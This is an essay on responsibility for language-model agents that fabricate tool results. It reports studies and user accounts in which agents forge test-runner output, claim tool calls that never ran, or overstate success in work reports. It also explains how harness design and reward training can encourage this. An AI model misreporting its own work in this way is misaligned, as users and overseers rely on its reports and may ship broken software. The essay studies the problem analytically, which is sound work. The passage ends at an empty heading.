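# Who Is Responsible When a Language Model Fabricates a Tool Result: The Predictor, the Assistant Character, the Developer or the Operator

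## What a fabricated tool result is, and who might be blamed for it

A fabricated tool result is text in which a language model presents output from software that never ran or that returned something else. The problem arises with agents, which are language models that companies connect to outside programs ("tools"), such as search engines, databases and test runners, to carry out tasks with many steps. People who give an agent a task rarely follow every step. They read the report at the end, and if it cites a test that never ran, they may release broken software relying on it.

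People disagree about who is responsible for such a report, in part because they disagree about who made it. On one view, a language model only continues a text in a plausible way, and nothing in it lied. On another, the assistant the user was talking to made a false statement and is responsible for it. The developer, which trained and released the model, and the operator, which deployed it with particular instructions and tools, might also be blamed. Sometimes they are the same company.

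### The agent loop

A user asks the model to do something, such as fix a bug and check that the tests pass. A program around the model, called the harness, puts the request into a transcript with the operator's instructions and a list of the available tools, then feeds the transcript to the model. The model writes a continuation. If the continuation is a tool call (a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments), the harness runs the tool and adds the tool's output, called the tool result, to the transcript. The model then continues from the longer transcript, either with another call or with a report to the user.

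Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a documentation page for people who build on the company's Claude models, says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The customer's own code runs most tools, but Anthropic's servers run a few, such as web search. The developer may therefore run some of the tools even when another company is the operator.

All of this reaches the model as one long text with labelled turns. OpenAI's guide to "harmony", the transcript format on which it trained its gpt-oss models, gives every message one of five roles: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. Despite their name, "developer" messages usually come from the operator, because they hold the instructions of whoever deploys the model. A tool message names the tool as its author and then gives the output, such as a temperature of 20 and a note that it is sunny. That output is evidence about the weather only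 because software put it there. It is otherwise ordinary text, so a model that can write an assistant's turn can also write a convincing tool message. A harness normally guards against this with a stop sequence, a marker at which the model stops writing so that software can supply what comes next.

### The predictor and the Assistant character

In pre-training, the first of two phases in building a language model, developers train a network on an enormous body of text to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) write the result as $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$, the probability of each possible next token given the tokens so far. To produce text, a program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the context and repeats. The trained network is the *predictor*. It assigns these probabilities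 whoever's turn it is, so the program continues a transcript that breaks off halfway through a tool message in the same way as one that breaks off halfway through an answer.

In post-training, developers adjust the network on dialogues between a user and an assistant to make the assistant's turns more helpful and accurate. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) distinguish the network from the speaker of those turns, whom they call the Assistant and compare to a character in a story that the network generates. In one of their examples, a model that has only been pre-trained completes a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the job himself and writes her a lukewarm reference. A reader needs David's motive to make sense of the plot, but no one would say that the network wanted the job. The Assistant is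 the same kind of character, with traits shaped by post-training.

A game of twenty questions shows how much the character can differ from the predictor. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a user asking a chatbot to think of an object and answer yes-or-no questions about it. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. The character claims to have had an object in mind from the start, but the process that produced its words had never chosen one. The paper calls such characters *simulacra* and calls the model, together with the sampling program and the user interface, a *simulator*.

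The simulator view holds that a language model is a predictor that produces characters and settings without being any of them. The settings matter as much as the characters here, because the predictor would also have made up a test runner that exists only in the transcript.

### One test suite, three cases

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug and then run the project's test suite, a set of small checks that a test runner executes. If all goes well, the test runner prints a line such as "42 passed", the harness adds that line to the transcript, and the assistant reports it.

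In **Case 1** the model writes the call to the test runner, then writes the result, "42 passed", itself. It then writes an assistant turn telling the user that all 42 tests passed. The invented result is a *forged tool result*, and the sentence to the user is a *false report*. *AgentAM* (2026), a paper on an agent that advises on laser powder bed fusion (a form of 3D printing), documents the pattern. In 725 runs without working tools, the agent's language model never told the user that it could not reach them. In 17.5% of the runs it wrote both a tool call and its result, and presented the invented values as real, including a "spatter index" of 1.41 with a confidence interval. In a further 62.9% it stopped after the call, which would have left the user with markup instead of an answer. These runs were a stress test, so the figures don't show how often Case 1 happens when the tools are connected.

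In **Case 2**, the model makes no call, but the assistant writes that it ran the tests and that 42 passed. This is a false report without a forged tool result. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, checked the logs of 13 models, most of them now old, on simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. Depending on the model, 0 to 42.5% of the logs contained reported results although no call had been executed. Many of these logs were hybrids of Cases 1 and 2, in which the model wrote a call and a final answer in one go and the harness accepted the answer without running the call.

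Newer agents fabricate results in subtler ways. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, describes a case in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for the output of its final program in a report, although it had never run the version it delivered.

Plain Case 2 may be uncommon in the leading coding products. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) found that two of them, Claude Code and Codex CLI, ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps with readable tool calls. An agent that runs the tests can still misreport the results. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compares each agent's final message with its command log and counts, among other things, runs that claim passing tests when no test ran.

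In **Case 3** the model makes the call, the harness runs it, and the software returns a blank, but the assistant still reports 42 passes. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, built 1,024 items to test this kind of situation by forcing a tool call and then returning something unusable. They ran Google's gemini-2.5-flash under a prompt like one an operator might write, and scored the 688 items whose question fell within the tool's stated purpose. In 14.10% of these, the model either asserted a value that the tool had not supplied or gave a false excuse for withholding one. The rate was 8.1% on the 86 items where the tool returned an empty result marked "ok", and zero where it returned an explicit error.

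A harness can pass such a warning along using the error flag described in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, so whether Case 3 arises depends partly on what the software reports about its own failure. An assistant that took blank output to mean "no failures" would be misreading it, which is a milder mistake than reporting the number 42, since no reading of blank output could produce that number. Sethi and colleagues count that kind of misreading as fabrication too.

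All three cases belong to a much wider class of unreliable reports. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of 435 work reports from real coding sessions. That figure covers far more than fabricated tool results, so it can't be used as their rate. In a separate set of 339 claims, taken from exchanges where the user objected and the agent backed down, 69.3% overstated how well the task had gone, sometimes after the agent had made real edits and run tests that passed.

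The user in the running example reads the same false sentence in every case, but the falsehood does not always enter the transcript at the same point. In Case 1, it enters in a line formatted as a tool result, which reads "42 passed". The model then writes the assistant's report, which agrees with that line. If the Assistant is considered as a character who goes by what the transcript contains, it may be relaying in good faith a result that it takes to be real. In Case 2 the transcript contains no tool result, and in Case 3 it contains an empty one, so the falsehood begins with the assistant's own sentence.

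In Case 1, the same network wrote both the forged line and the report. Someone who cares only about where text comes from will see little difference between Cases 1 and 2, but someone who cares about which speaker misled the user will see a large one.

### Four questions in one

"Who is responsible for the 42 passes?" can mean at least four things.

Asking who is responsible can mean asking who *caused* the false report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes causal from moral responsibility. A young child can cause an outcome without being morally responsible for it, and so can an adult who flips a switch with no reason to expect the explosion that follows. In the running example, the causes include the probabilities in the network, the training that produced them, a harness that let the model keep writing after its tool call, and a test runner that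 failed without an error message.

"Who is responsible?" can mean who is *answerable*, or who the user may properly demand reasons and a correction from. For example, the user might ask, "Why did you tell me the tests passed?" *Moral and Criminal Responsibility*, a chapter on the duty to answer in morals and in criminal law, sets two conditions for such a demand. The person making it must be ready to listen to the reply, and must consider the other party's capacities at the time of asking as well as at the time of the act.

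Another question is who is *blameworthy*, meaning who deserves censure. Most philosophers think a person must have some control over an act to be blameworthy for it. They usually also require that the person either knew or was at fault for not knowing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* surveys the rival versions of this knowledge requirement.

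Finally, someone may be *liable*, which means they have a legal duty to bear the cost of the harm. A party can be liable without being blameworthy, as when a company has to pay for damage that none of its staff foresaw.

Gary Watson's 1996 article "Two Faces of Responsibility" distinguished two kinds of moral responsibility in human beings, attributability and accountability. An act is attributable to a person when it comes from her values and so reveals something about what she stands for. Accountability concerns what people demand of one another and how they treat those who fall short, so it raises a question of fairness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Watson allowed that a man's cruelty might be fully his own, and that his squalid early circumstances might still be a reason to moderate the blame. In *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, Levy's test for accountability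 is whether sanctions can fairly be applied to the person for what he did.

David Shoemaker, in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), argued for a third conception of responsibility, answerability. He later developed the theory in *Responsibility from the Margins*. According to a review of that book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, attributability evaluates character, answerability evaluates judgment, and accountability evaluates regard for others. The review also points out that someone may therefore be responsible in one of these ways and not in another, which matters for unusual agents. Smith's 2012 reply, published under the same main title, defends a single unified account instead, and she and others use the word "answerability" in senses of their own. The everyday sense, a proper demand for reasons and correction, does not depend on how that dispute is resolved.

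These distinctions are easy to apply to a human colleague. If he told you that 42 tests had passed because he had read a log that somebody else had forged, you might question his judgment for trusting the log, and you would want a correction, but you would hardly accuse him of contempt for you. If he had never run the tests and told you they had passed anyway, you would also draw conclusions about his character. Whether any of this applies to the Assistant depends on what sort of thing the Assistant is.

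Watson also observed, in a line that *Holding others responsible* quotes, that responsibility has three parts: someone is responsible *to* others *for* something. An operator can be both the one who is responsible and one of those others, since it may owe its users an explanation for the false report and also have a complaint against the developer.

### The candidates

Each of the four questions has four candidate answers, and nothing requires the same candidate to be the answer to all of them.

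The *predictor* produced every word the model added to the transcript, including the forged line in Case 1. The *Assistant character* spoke the sentence that misled the user. The *developer* released the model and chose the training that shaped both the predictor and the character. The *operator* wrote the instructions, connected the tools and chose or built the harness, which failed to stop the model after its call in Case 1 and passed along a blank result without a warning in Case 3.

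## How a language model comes to write its own tool result

After the model writes its call to the test runner, the network still assigns a probability to every possible next token, as it does at any other point in the transcript. Most of that probability normally falls on a marker that ends the assistant's turn, and the rest falls on other tokens, including those that open a tool message.

Suppose the sampling program draws one of those. The transcript now ends with the opening of a message from the test runner. Test output usually follows such an opening, so a line like "42 passed" becomes a probable continuation, and an assistant turn reporting 42 passes would most naturally come next. The model went wrong at a single token, where it should have ended its turn. Everything after that may be a good prediction of how such a transcript continues.

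The network also gets no separate record of which tokens came from software. It continues from a forged "42 passed" as it would from a real one, unless something in the wording shows that it is forged.

### What stops a model after a tool call

The end-of-turn marker is itself a prediction. Developers raise its probability in post-training, using dialogues in which the assistant's turn ends after a call, but they can't make it certain, and agents make a great many calls. Suppose a model ends its turn correctly after 98% of its calls, and that each call is independent of the others. The chance that it does so 50 times in a row is about 36%, so the chance of at least one run-on in 50 calls is

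$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64.$$

That chance falls below 1% only if the model fails to end its turn correctly after fewer than about one in 5,000 calls.

The harness can stop a run-on before the model writes a forged result. If the operator has set the label that opens every tool result as a stop sequence, generation ends when the model produces that label. This doesn't stop a result written under a different heading or in the middle of an ordinary sentence.

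The parser, the part of the harness that reads the model's output and acts on it, can also catch the error. If the output contains a call, a forged result and a report, a strict parser runs the call and discards the rest, but a lenient one may accept the report as the final answer and never run the call.

With native function calling, the model writes its calls in a format the developer trained it on, and the developer's software passes each call to the harness as a separate object, so the operator doesn't have to pick calls out of free text. Even then, the model may follow the format only because of its training. In *better models worse tools*, the software developer Ronacher contrasts two ways to get a valid call: asking the model for one and checking the output afterwards, or constraining the sampler so that it cannot draw a token that would break the format. Without constraints, he writes,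 the model is "merely following a learned convention."

Ronacher wrote about invented fields in calls to a file-editing tool, which is a different fault from an invented result. In the bad calls he inspected, the model wrote the text of the edit correctly and then added made-up fields at the end. He could not reproduce the fault with a fresh one-line request. It appeared in long histories where the model had already read files and diagnosed a problem, and he needed another user's transcripts to trigger it.

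If run-ons depend on the history in the same way, they would cluster in certain sessions, and the example is wrong to treat them as independent. A model that runs on after 20% of calls in one session out of ten, and never in the others, has an average failure rate of 2%. Only about 10% of its 50-call sessions would contain a run-on, but those sessions would average ten run-ons each. An operator who tested the model on a few short conversations could easily see none of them.

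### When the harness accepts an answer without running the call

Gurram gives the most detailed account of a harness letting false reports through. His 13 agents worked in a ReAct loop, a text format in which the model writes a line beginning "Action:" to call a tool, receives an observation from the harness, and writes a line beginning "Final Answer:" when it has finished. The harness set no stop sequence, and its parser prioritized the final answer, so if the model wrote a final answer straight after an action, the episode ended before the tool ran.

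The nine proprietary models produced 469 traces (logs of single runs) in which the harness executed no tool call. In 462 of them, the model wrote an action and a final answer together. The harness in this experiment was designed to alter the first tool call before running it, but that alteration can't explain the fabrications, because the harness never had a call to alter in these runs.

Gurram's figures for the separate models add up to 272 fabrications among the 469 answers. He did not count empty answers, placeholders, refusals or statements of what the agent intended to do. GPT-4.1-mini labelled the answers, and Gurram treats its labels as provisional until people have checked them. He describes a false report rather than a forged tool result, because the model followed its action with a final answer giving the result it predicted.

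All of the agents ran at temperature 0, where the sampling program always takes the most probable token. The run-ons therefore occurred because carrying on to an answer was the most probable continuation for these models in this format, not because of unlucky draws like those in the 98% example.

Qwen2.5-14B called tools in only 61% of its runs when it had to use the ReAct text format, but in 93.5% when Gurram switched it to native function calling. Gurram concludes that the model and the harness jointly produced the fabrication, and his results for other models support the view that the model matters as well as the harness. GPT-4.1-nano faced the same lenient parser, yet it issued calls in 99% of its traces and fabricated in only 0.5%, compared with 38.5% for Gemini-2.0-Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. Across the 13 models, those that failed to call a tool more often also tended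 to fabricate more often (a rank correlation of 0.88). The fabrication rates are lower bounds, because the rule used to detect fabrication missed about a third of the cases that the judge flagged.

A forum post, *Qwen3 Fabricates Tool Results and Ignores Safety Contracts*, also reports large differences between models. In 148 experiments on five models, Qwen3 falsely claimed to have used tools, while the Llama models and Kimi K2 passed. With only about 30 experiments per model, the post adds slight support for Gurram's finding.

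Gurram's tools were simulated, so he ran a separate pilot to test whether real ones would make a difference. Four OpenAI models attempted the same 80 tasks with both kinds of tools. They fabricated in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones, a difference well within the 10-point margin he had set in advance. One of the four, GPT-4.1, fabricated 8.8 percentage points less often with real tools. In most of the pairs where the outcomes differed, one run called a tool and the other didn't, so the runs had diverged before either kind of tool could have had any effect.

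The current version of the study replaces two earlier ones, and Gurram has withdrawn several of their claims, including that errors propagate with a probability of about 0.62 and that a runtime monitor reduced hallucination on every model that called tools. His figure for the precision of the fabrication rule is now based on 734 traces, up from 40. Since most of the models are old and the rates apply to one harness, the study is a better guide to how fabrication happens than to how often it happens now.

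### When the prompt describes tools that are missing

The stress test in *AgentAM* ran Claude Opus 4.5 with an empty tool list but kept the working agent's system prompt, which instructs the model to use tools for every quantitative answer. The model wrote a tool call as ordinary text in 80.4% of the 725 runs.

That 80.4% includes the 17.5% of runs in which the model also forged a result. So when the model wrote a call that nothing could run, it also wrote the result a little over one time in five. In the rest of those runs it stopped after the call, which suggests that the learned habit of stopping there often persisted even without a working tool.

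How often the model forged results depended heavily on the type of request. It forged them in 39% of runs that required a unit conversion and 37% of those with a follow-up question. When users asked for a line scan, a series of predictions across a range of settings, it forged none, but in 98% of runs it wrote a call and stopped. It invented no calls when users asked about other alloys.

The paper's test was repeated with two other system prompts because the original may have encouraged the imitation. Under a neutral prompt, which told the model only that it was an assistant for this kind of printing, the invented calls disappeared. But in 90% of the 505 runs that asked for predictions or recommended settings, the model still supplied numbers, verdicts or settings, and it never disclosed that it had no predictive model to consult. In 5% it presented them as the output of a model or database.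 So most of these answers were unsupported estimates, and only a few would count as fabricated tool results.

The other prompt told the model to admit when no predictive model was available and not to invent its outputs. The model admitted this in 80% of answers, but 70% then gave estimated values anyway. The results from the three prompts suggest that the fabrication took the form of a tool call with a result because the original prompt mentioned tools, but that the model was ready to supply a number regardless.

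With the tools connected, the same model reported spatter values accurately, matching the tool in all 385 runs where both gave one. When a user asked about a power or speed outside the range used to train the predictive models, the tool moved the value to the nearest limit and reported the adjusted value, but not the range. In 8 of 50 such runs, the model still filled in the missing range and got it wrong. Once the tool also returned the range, all 50 answers gave it correctly.

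### How training treats a forged result

Developers who train an agent on transcripts have to decide which tokens the network should learn to predict. They commonly leave out the tool results, a practice called loss masking. The quantity that training tries to reduce is

$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $p$ is the probability that the network gave to that token. The mask $m_t$ is 1 on tokens that the model wrote and 0 on tokens that real tools supplied. Reducing $L$ makes the model's own tokens more probable. A real "42 passed" adds nothing to the sum, although the network still reads the line and learns to write its report in the light of it.

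*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, sets the mask to 1 for the model's reasoning, tool calls and final answer, and to 0 for tool results and retrieved passages, because training would otherwise reinforce text that the model never chose. *Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?* (2025), which trains small models to use a search system, gives another reason. Training on retrieved text would encourage a model to generate external content when it should be learning when and how to search.

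Masking seems to produce better agents. *Search-R1* (2025) compared training with and without the mask on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and found that masking made training more stable and improved performance. A comparison of performance can't establish whether models trained this way also forge fewer results, though they may, since they have had less practice at writing them. Masking in post-training also doesn't remove whatever the network learned in pre-training about what test output looks like.

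The mask has an awkward consequence in reinforcement learning, where the model attempts a task and the developer's software scores the attempt. In a simple version, each attempt earns a reward $R$, and the trainer subtracts a typical reward $b$ to see whether the attempt went better or worse than usual. The quantity to reduce becomes

$$L_{\text{RL}} = -(R - b)\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

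If a successful attempt receives a reward of 1 and the typical reward is 0.4, every token the model wrote in that attempt gets a weight of 0.6, and training makes it more probable. A "42 passed" from the real test runner gets no weight. If the model forged that line and attributed it to the test runner, then $m_t = 1$, because the model wrote it, and the forgery gets the same weight as the code that fixed the bug.

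This is an inference from the definitions of the mask and the reward, not a measured effect. *R-Search* (2025), another method for training search agents, does something similar. It masks the retrieved documents but not the "evidence" that the model writes from them, so that training improves how the model selects and uses information. Text about a tool's output can therefore earn credit when the model wrote it, and the model would also have written a forged result. However, a program that finds tool results by their tags, without tracking who wrote them, would mask the forged line too. It would still give credit to the false report that follows.

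Whether training rewards a fabricated tool result depends on how the model's work is scored. If the developer's software runs its own tests on the code, a forged "42 passed" doesn't raise the score, although training still reinforces the forgery along with the rest of the output when the fix happens to work. If the scorer reads only the final answer, the fabrication itself can raise the score.

Gurram shows that a scorer of that kind can be badly wrong. On 306 traces from Gemini-2.0-Flash, a simple text match rated 63.4% of the answers correct, while a check against the tools' real outputs rated 5.6% correct. The model had executed no tool in 94% of the traces. The text match accepted answers that mentioned the right city or event title, which a model can copy from the question.

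People made similar mistakes when they graded a sample of traces against descriptions of the tasks. Their majority verdict differed from the log-based check in 18 cases, and in eight of those the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool. Gurram used all of these scores to evaluate models, but a developer who used such scores as rewards would be training a model to report results from tools that never ran.

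Training can also hide a model's tendency to keep writing past the end of a tool call. If the developer's harness always stops generation there, the model never runs on during training, so the reward never penalizes it for doing so. An operator whose harness lacks that stop sequence may be the first to see what the model writes after a call.

### Missing results and imitated ones

People who use coding agents for everyday work have also reported fabrications, and some of their accounts attribute them to a gap in the transcript. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run several tool calls from one turn in parallel. According to *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026), an unofficial page that also advertises a paid handbook on the problem, one failing call could cancel the others in its batch, and their results then came back empty or marked as cancelled. This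 left the model in a situation like Case 3.

The page summarises two user reports from Claude Code's public issue tracker. In issue 63538, a user reported that the model had made up tool output, and even a user instruction, after a partly cancelled batch. In issue 63884, a user reported that Opus 4.8 had begun to give results before its parallel tasks had finished. These second-hand accounts include no controlled test, so at best they suggest a possible cause.

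The invented instruction is the most interesting detail, if the account is right. Post-training shapes the assistant's turns, so a model that writes a turn for the user looks very much like a predictor continuing the transcript. But the page also describes the invention as "a restated user instruction", so the model may only have misquoted the user within its own turn.

In other reports, the result had not yet arrived or the call was never made. *Two unrelated Claude Code Opus 4.8 failures hit the same week* (Yurukusa, 2026) describes a flight search in which the model quoted $891 per person before the search had returned. The search then returned a price of about $645. In another report, a plain example of Case 2, a user checked the raw log for a call that the model claimed to have made and found none.

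Some users said the fabrications stopped or became much rarer when they went back to Opus 4.7. Yurukusa also recommends the older model but admits to having no controlled test showing that it helps. If the users are right, the harness can't be the only cause, because they changed the model but kept using the same product.

Classmethod's *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.161* (2026), published in early June, reports that Anthropic changed the harness so that a failing shell command no longer cancelled the other calls in its batch. This removed one source of empty results. But Yurukusa cites a report of 12 June, on version 2.1.173, in which the model claimed to have edited files and created a software release although the logs showed no matching tool execution. If the user read the logs correctly, cancelled batches were probably not the only trigger.

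Users of other companies' products have made similar complaints. In *Antigravity bug*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user of Google's Antigravity coding agent describes a test report of "100% success". The user searched the repository's history and found that the component the agent claimed to have built had never existed there.

Too many examples of successful tool calls in a transcript can also lead a model to fabricate one. The trade publication TechNewsWorld describes a system that gave its model a compressed history of earlier turns, with markers showing where a tool had run. After many compressed turns, the model began to write the markers as plain text without calling any tool. The developers had assumed that the repeated markers would reinforce the rule that the agent must back its actions with real tool calls.

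Those responses then entered the compressed history, where they looked the same as records of real tool runs. Each one gave the predictor another example to continue from, so a model that at first ended its turn correctly after 98% of calls might soon do so less often.

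## The case for blaming the predictor, and whether prediction can be a lie

When a network writes the test runner's output itself, it is continuing a transcript, as its developers trained it to do. One could argue that a fabricated "42 passed" is therefore only a prediction, and that nobody lied. This argument draws on the simulator view, which was originally an account of models that had only been pre-trained.

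### The simulator view in its original form

The view takes its name from *Simulators* (2022), an essay about GPT-3 and similar networks by the pseudonymous writer janus. Janus compares the network to the laws of physics, which govern how people and rocks move but have no preference about where anyone ends up. A network can likewise continue a story in which one character wants to help a user and another wants to cheat her, and it would continue the opposite story just as readily.

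When a student gets an exam question wrong, we conclude that the student hasn't mastered the material, not that the laws of physics haven't, even though those laws moved the student's pen. Another student, subject to the same laws, gets the question right. Janus similarly attributes beliefs, knowledge and intentions to the characters, but warns that the analogy is imperfect, because physical laws and the things they govern play different roles from a network and its text.

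Janus also considers whether the network might be an actor who cares only about playing parts well. Such an actor would have reasons to steer conversations towards predictable text, to improve itself and to resist shutdown. Pre-training doesn't encourage any of this, because the network predicts text that already exists, and nobody samples its output and scores the consequences. Janus therefore sees no need to suppose that anyone is playing the characters.

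Pre-training doesn't specifically reward truth either. The network does well when its probabilities match real text, which includes fiction, boasting and honest mistakes.

Shanahan and colleagues are just as firm that the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals, and they deny that it schemes by playing characters for its own ends. With a dialogue agent, they write, "it is role-play all the way down." Such an agent cannot literally state a falsehood in good faith or set out to deceive anyone, but it can play characters who do. It can say something false in three ways. It can make something up. It can play an honest character when its training has left it with wrong information, as when a model trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup names France as the reigning champions. Or it can play a character who is deceiving the user.

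They propose regenerating the answer to tell invention, honest mistakes and deception apart. Invented answers should vary widely between attempts, while honest mistakes should stay much the same. A deceptive character's answers may also be stable, but asking the same question in a different context might expose the deception, because a liar adjusts the story to what each listener knows.

The World Cup example doesn't fit a test report, because training can't give a network the result of a test run that the user asked for a minute ago. In Case 1, however, the forged line has the same effect as the outdated training data, since an honest character could repeat it. In Cases 2 and 3, nothing in the transcript shows 42 passes, so on this account the model was either making the number up or playing a deceiver.

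Both works describe networks before post-training. Shanahan and colleagues say so, and add that further training might blur the line between the simulator and its characters. The restriction matters even more to janus's case against the actor, because a developer who trains a coding agent by reinforcement learning does sample its output and score the consequences. This doesn't prove that the finished network wants anything, but it removes one of janus's main reasons for thinking that it doesn't. In *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs*, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes offers the speculative idea, as she calls it, that a simulated agent could also become part of the network, perhaps by accident. People who picture the network as a "masked shoggoth", an alien agent behind a friendly character, already think that it has aims of its own.

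### The argument, step by step

In Case 1, where the model forged the test runner's line, someone who accepts the simulator view could argue as follows:

1. The predictor wrote everything after the tool call, including the line "42 passed".
2. Predicting how a transcript continues is not asserting anything, so the predictor asserted nothing.
3. The Assistant did not write the line. It found the line in the transcript and repeated it.
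4. A speaker who repeats in good faith what looks like a genuine result does not lie.
5. Nobody else put the line in the transcript or told the user about it.

So the Assistant is innocent, and nobody lied.

Neither janus nor Shanahan and colleagues draw this conclusion. The exam example even counts against it, because it is the student who cheats, not the laws of physics.

The argument is weaker than it looks even in Case 1. Premise 3, that the Assistant only repeated the line, depends on the label above the line. If the model opened a tool message and wrote the line there, the words belong to the test runner, as a character in the transcript. But the 3D-printing agent in the *AgentAM* stress test wrote its tool calls as ordinary text in its own reply and followed some of them with made-up results, so it can hardly be said to have only repeated those results.

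Premise 4 is about good faith, which requires beliefs, so the argument has to treat the Assistant as a character who believes what the transcript contains. Such a character can also be dishonest, so a defender who relies on the Assistant's honesty in Case 1 can't dismiss the Assistant as a figure of speech in cases where the facts are less favourable.

They are less favourable in Cases 2 and 3, where the Assistant had no line reading "42 passed" to repeat. Premise 3 is therefore false in both cases. The Assistant cannot claim a good-faith mistake either, because a missing or blank result does not look like 42 passes. The predictor is still cleared in both cases because it asserted nothing, but that reason does not clear anyone else.

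The argument may therefore excuse few real fabrications. In the false reports Gurram counted, for example, the model wrote a call and then a final answer, with no tool result in between for the Assistant to repeat.

### Prediction and assertion

A prediction can be an assertion or a set of probabilities. A forecaster who tells you it will rain tomorrow is asserting something about the weather, and you can complain if she made it up. A language model's prediction is a set of probabilities for the next token. If the network gives "42" a probability of 0.3 after the opening of a test runner's message, that amounts at most to a claim that about three in ten such transcripts continue with "42", which could be accurate even if no test has run.

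Searle (1975), in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, lists the rules that govern an assertion. The speaker commits herself to the truth of what she says and to believing it. She must be able to give evidence or reasons for it, and it must not already be obvious to both her and her listener. Assigning a probability to a token involves none of this. Even people can produce sentences without asserting them, and *Assertion and Belief* (2026) treats quoting, acting a part and reciting as ways of speaking that do not present the content as the speaker's own claim. Premise 2 is therefore right about the predictor, at least if the predictor has no beliefs or aims, as the simulator view holds.

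The Assistant's report is different because it answers someone who asked whether the tests pass. Under Searle's evidence rule, the Assistant in Case 1 can at least cite a line in the transcript, although that line is forged. In Cases 2 and 3 it has no evidence to cite, so "42 tests passed" breaks the rule whatever the Assistant believed. The report can break the rule without being a lie, because a lie requires that the speaker didn't believe it and, on most accounts, meant to deceive.

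Whether a chatbot can assert anything is disputed. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) sorts theories of assertion into four families, which define assertion by its norms, effects, causes or accompanying commitments. Philosophers who define it by norms disagree about what those norms are.

In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) review the arguments for and against the view that chatbots make assertions, without separating the network from the character. In favour, they cite Butlin and Viebahn's suggestion that the right fine-tuning can give a network's outputs the function of being true or informative, though after pre-training alone the network may only have the function of producing probable text. Chatbots also seem to switch between stating, asking, quoting and pretending, and they often defend or retract their statements when challenged.

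Critics doubt that chatbots understand their words, have beliefs and intentions, or keep track of what their listeners think. Butlin and Viebahn themselves conclude that chatbots can't make assertions, because losing credibility isn't bad for a chatbot. They imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting bad readings. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to the reports, but it has no interests, so the reports don't work as sanctions.

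Williams and Bayne take an intermediate position. A toddler who says "zoo!" when asked what she did today is on the way to asserting that she went to the zoo, although she may not meet all the conditions yet. They call this proto-assertion and think chatbots do something similar, with a different mix of the relevant abilities. If they are right, the Assistant's report is close enough to an assertion that we can't dismiss it as only a prediction.

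*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) gives a reason not to put much weight on whether a model's outputs are called assertions. It accepts that a model without intentions may only make "quasi-assertions", but denies that this by itself makes them an inhuman form of communication. One example in the debate is an airport announcement. If it is an assertion when an employee makes it over the loudspeaker, why not when a computer does? A user who releases broken software because a model reported "42 tests passed" is in the same position whether or not that sentence counts as an assertion.

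### The excuse from fiction

A defender might grant that the Assistant's report looks like an assertion but reply that it belongs to a fiction. An actor who announces on stage that the king is dead hasn't lied to the audience. If the Assistant is a character, perhaps its lines aren't lies either.

Searle wanted to explain how a novelist can write false sentences without lying. His example is an Iris Murdoch novel that opens with Lieutenant Andrew Chase-White in a Dublin garden in 1916. Murdoch uses words in their ordinary meanings, and nothing in the text itself marks it as fiction. Searle argues that she is pretending to make assertions, but without aiming to deceive. He compares someone who pretends to be President Nixon in a game of charades with someone who does so to get past the Secret Service. He says the conventions of fiction suspend the usual commitments of assertion, and that fiction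 would seem to be merely lying to anyone who didn't understand those conventions.

The simulator view makes it hard to excuse a fabricated tool result as fiction. According to Searle, nobody can pretend without intending to, so whether a text is fiction depends on its author's intentions. If the predictor has no intentions, it can't lie, but it can't write fiction in this sense either.

The user hasn't agreed to a fiction either. Her agreement matters because Searle describes a contract between author and reader about how far the conventions of fiction reach. A defender might object that Searle lets the author decide whether a text is fiction, but the author does so by invoking those conventions. A colleague who privately thought of his test report as a short story would still have misled you.

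Searle determines what an author is committed to by asking what would count as a mistake. Murdoch made no mistake if Andrew Chase-White never existed, but a report of a test that never ran is wrong, because the user asked about her own software.

Calling the Assistant fictional doesn't change that. Most fiction refers to real things as well as invented ones. Searle says that if Sherlock Holmes and Watson walk from Baker Street to Paddington by an impossible route, Conan Doyle has blundered. The user's project is likewise real, even if the Assistant is no more real than Watson. Searle also points out that a novel can contain genuine assertions, such as Tolstoy's opening sentence about happy families in *Anna Karenina*.

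The strongest version of the excuse holds that the user is pretending too. Williams and Bayne discuss Mallory's theory that people who talk to a chatbot are playing make-believe, treating it as a fictional character who can speak, much as children treat a cardboard box as a fire engine. Williams and Bayne object that the theory makes chatbots too much like calculators. Even if Mallory is right, a user can pretend that someone is talking to them without pretending that their tests passed, and can still make a serious decision based on the reported result.

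Sometimes the user agrees to the fabrication. If she asks for a made-up terminal session to put in a tutorial, "42 passed" misleads nobody. An operator can't agree for her in a system prompt she never sees. Shanahan and colleagues similarly point out that if an agent tricks a user into sending real money to a real account, she would take little comfort in learning that the agent was only playing a role.

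### The objection from hallucination

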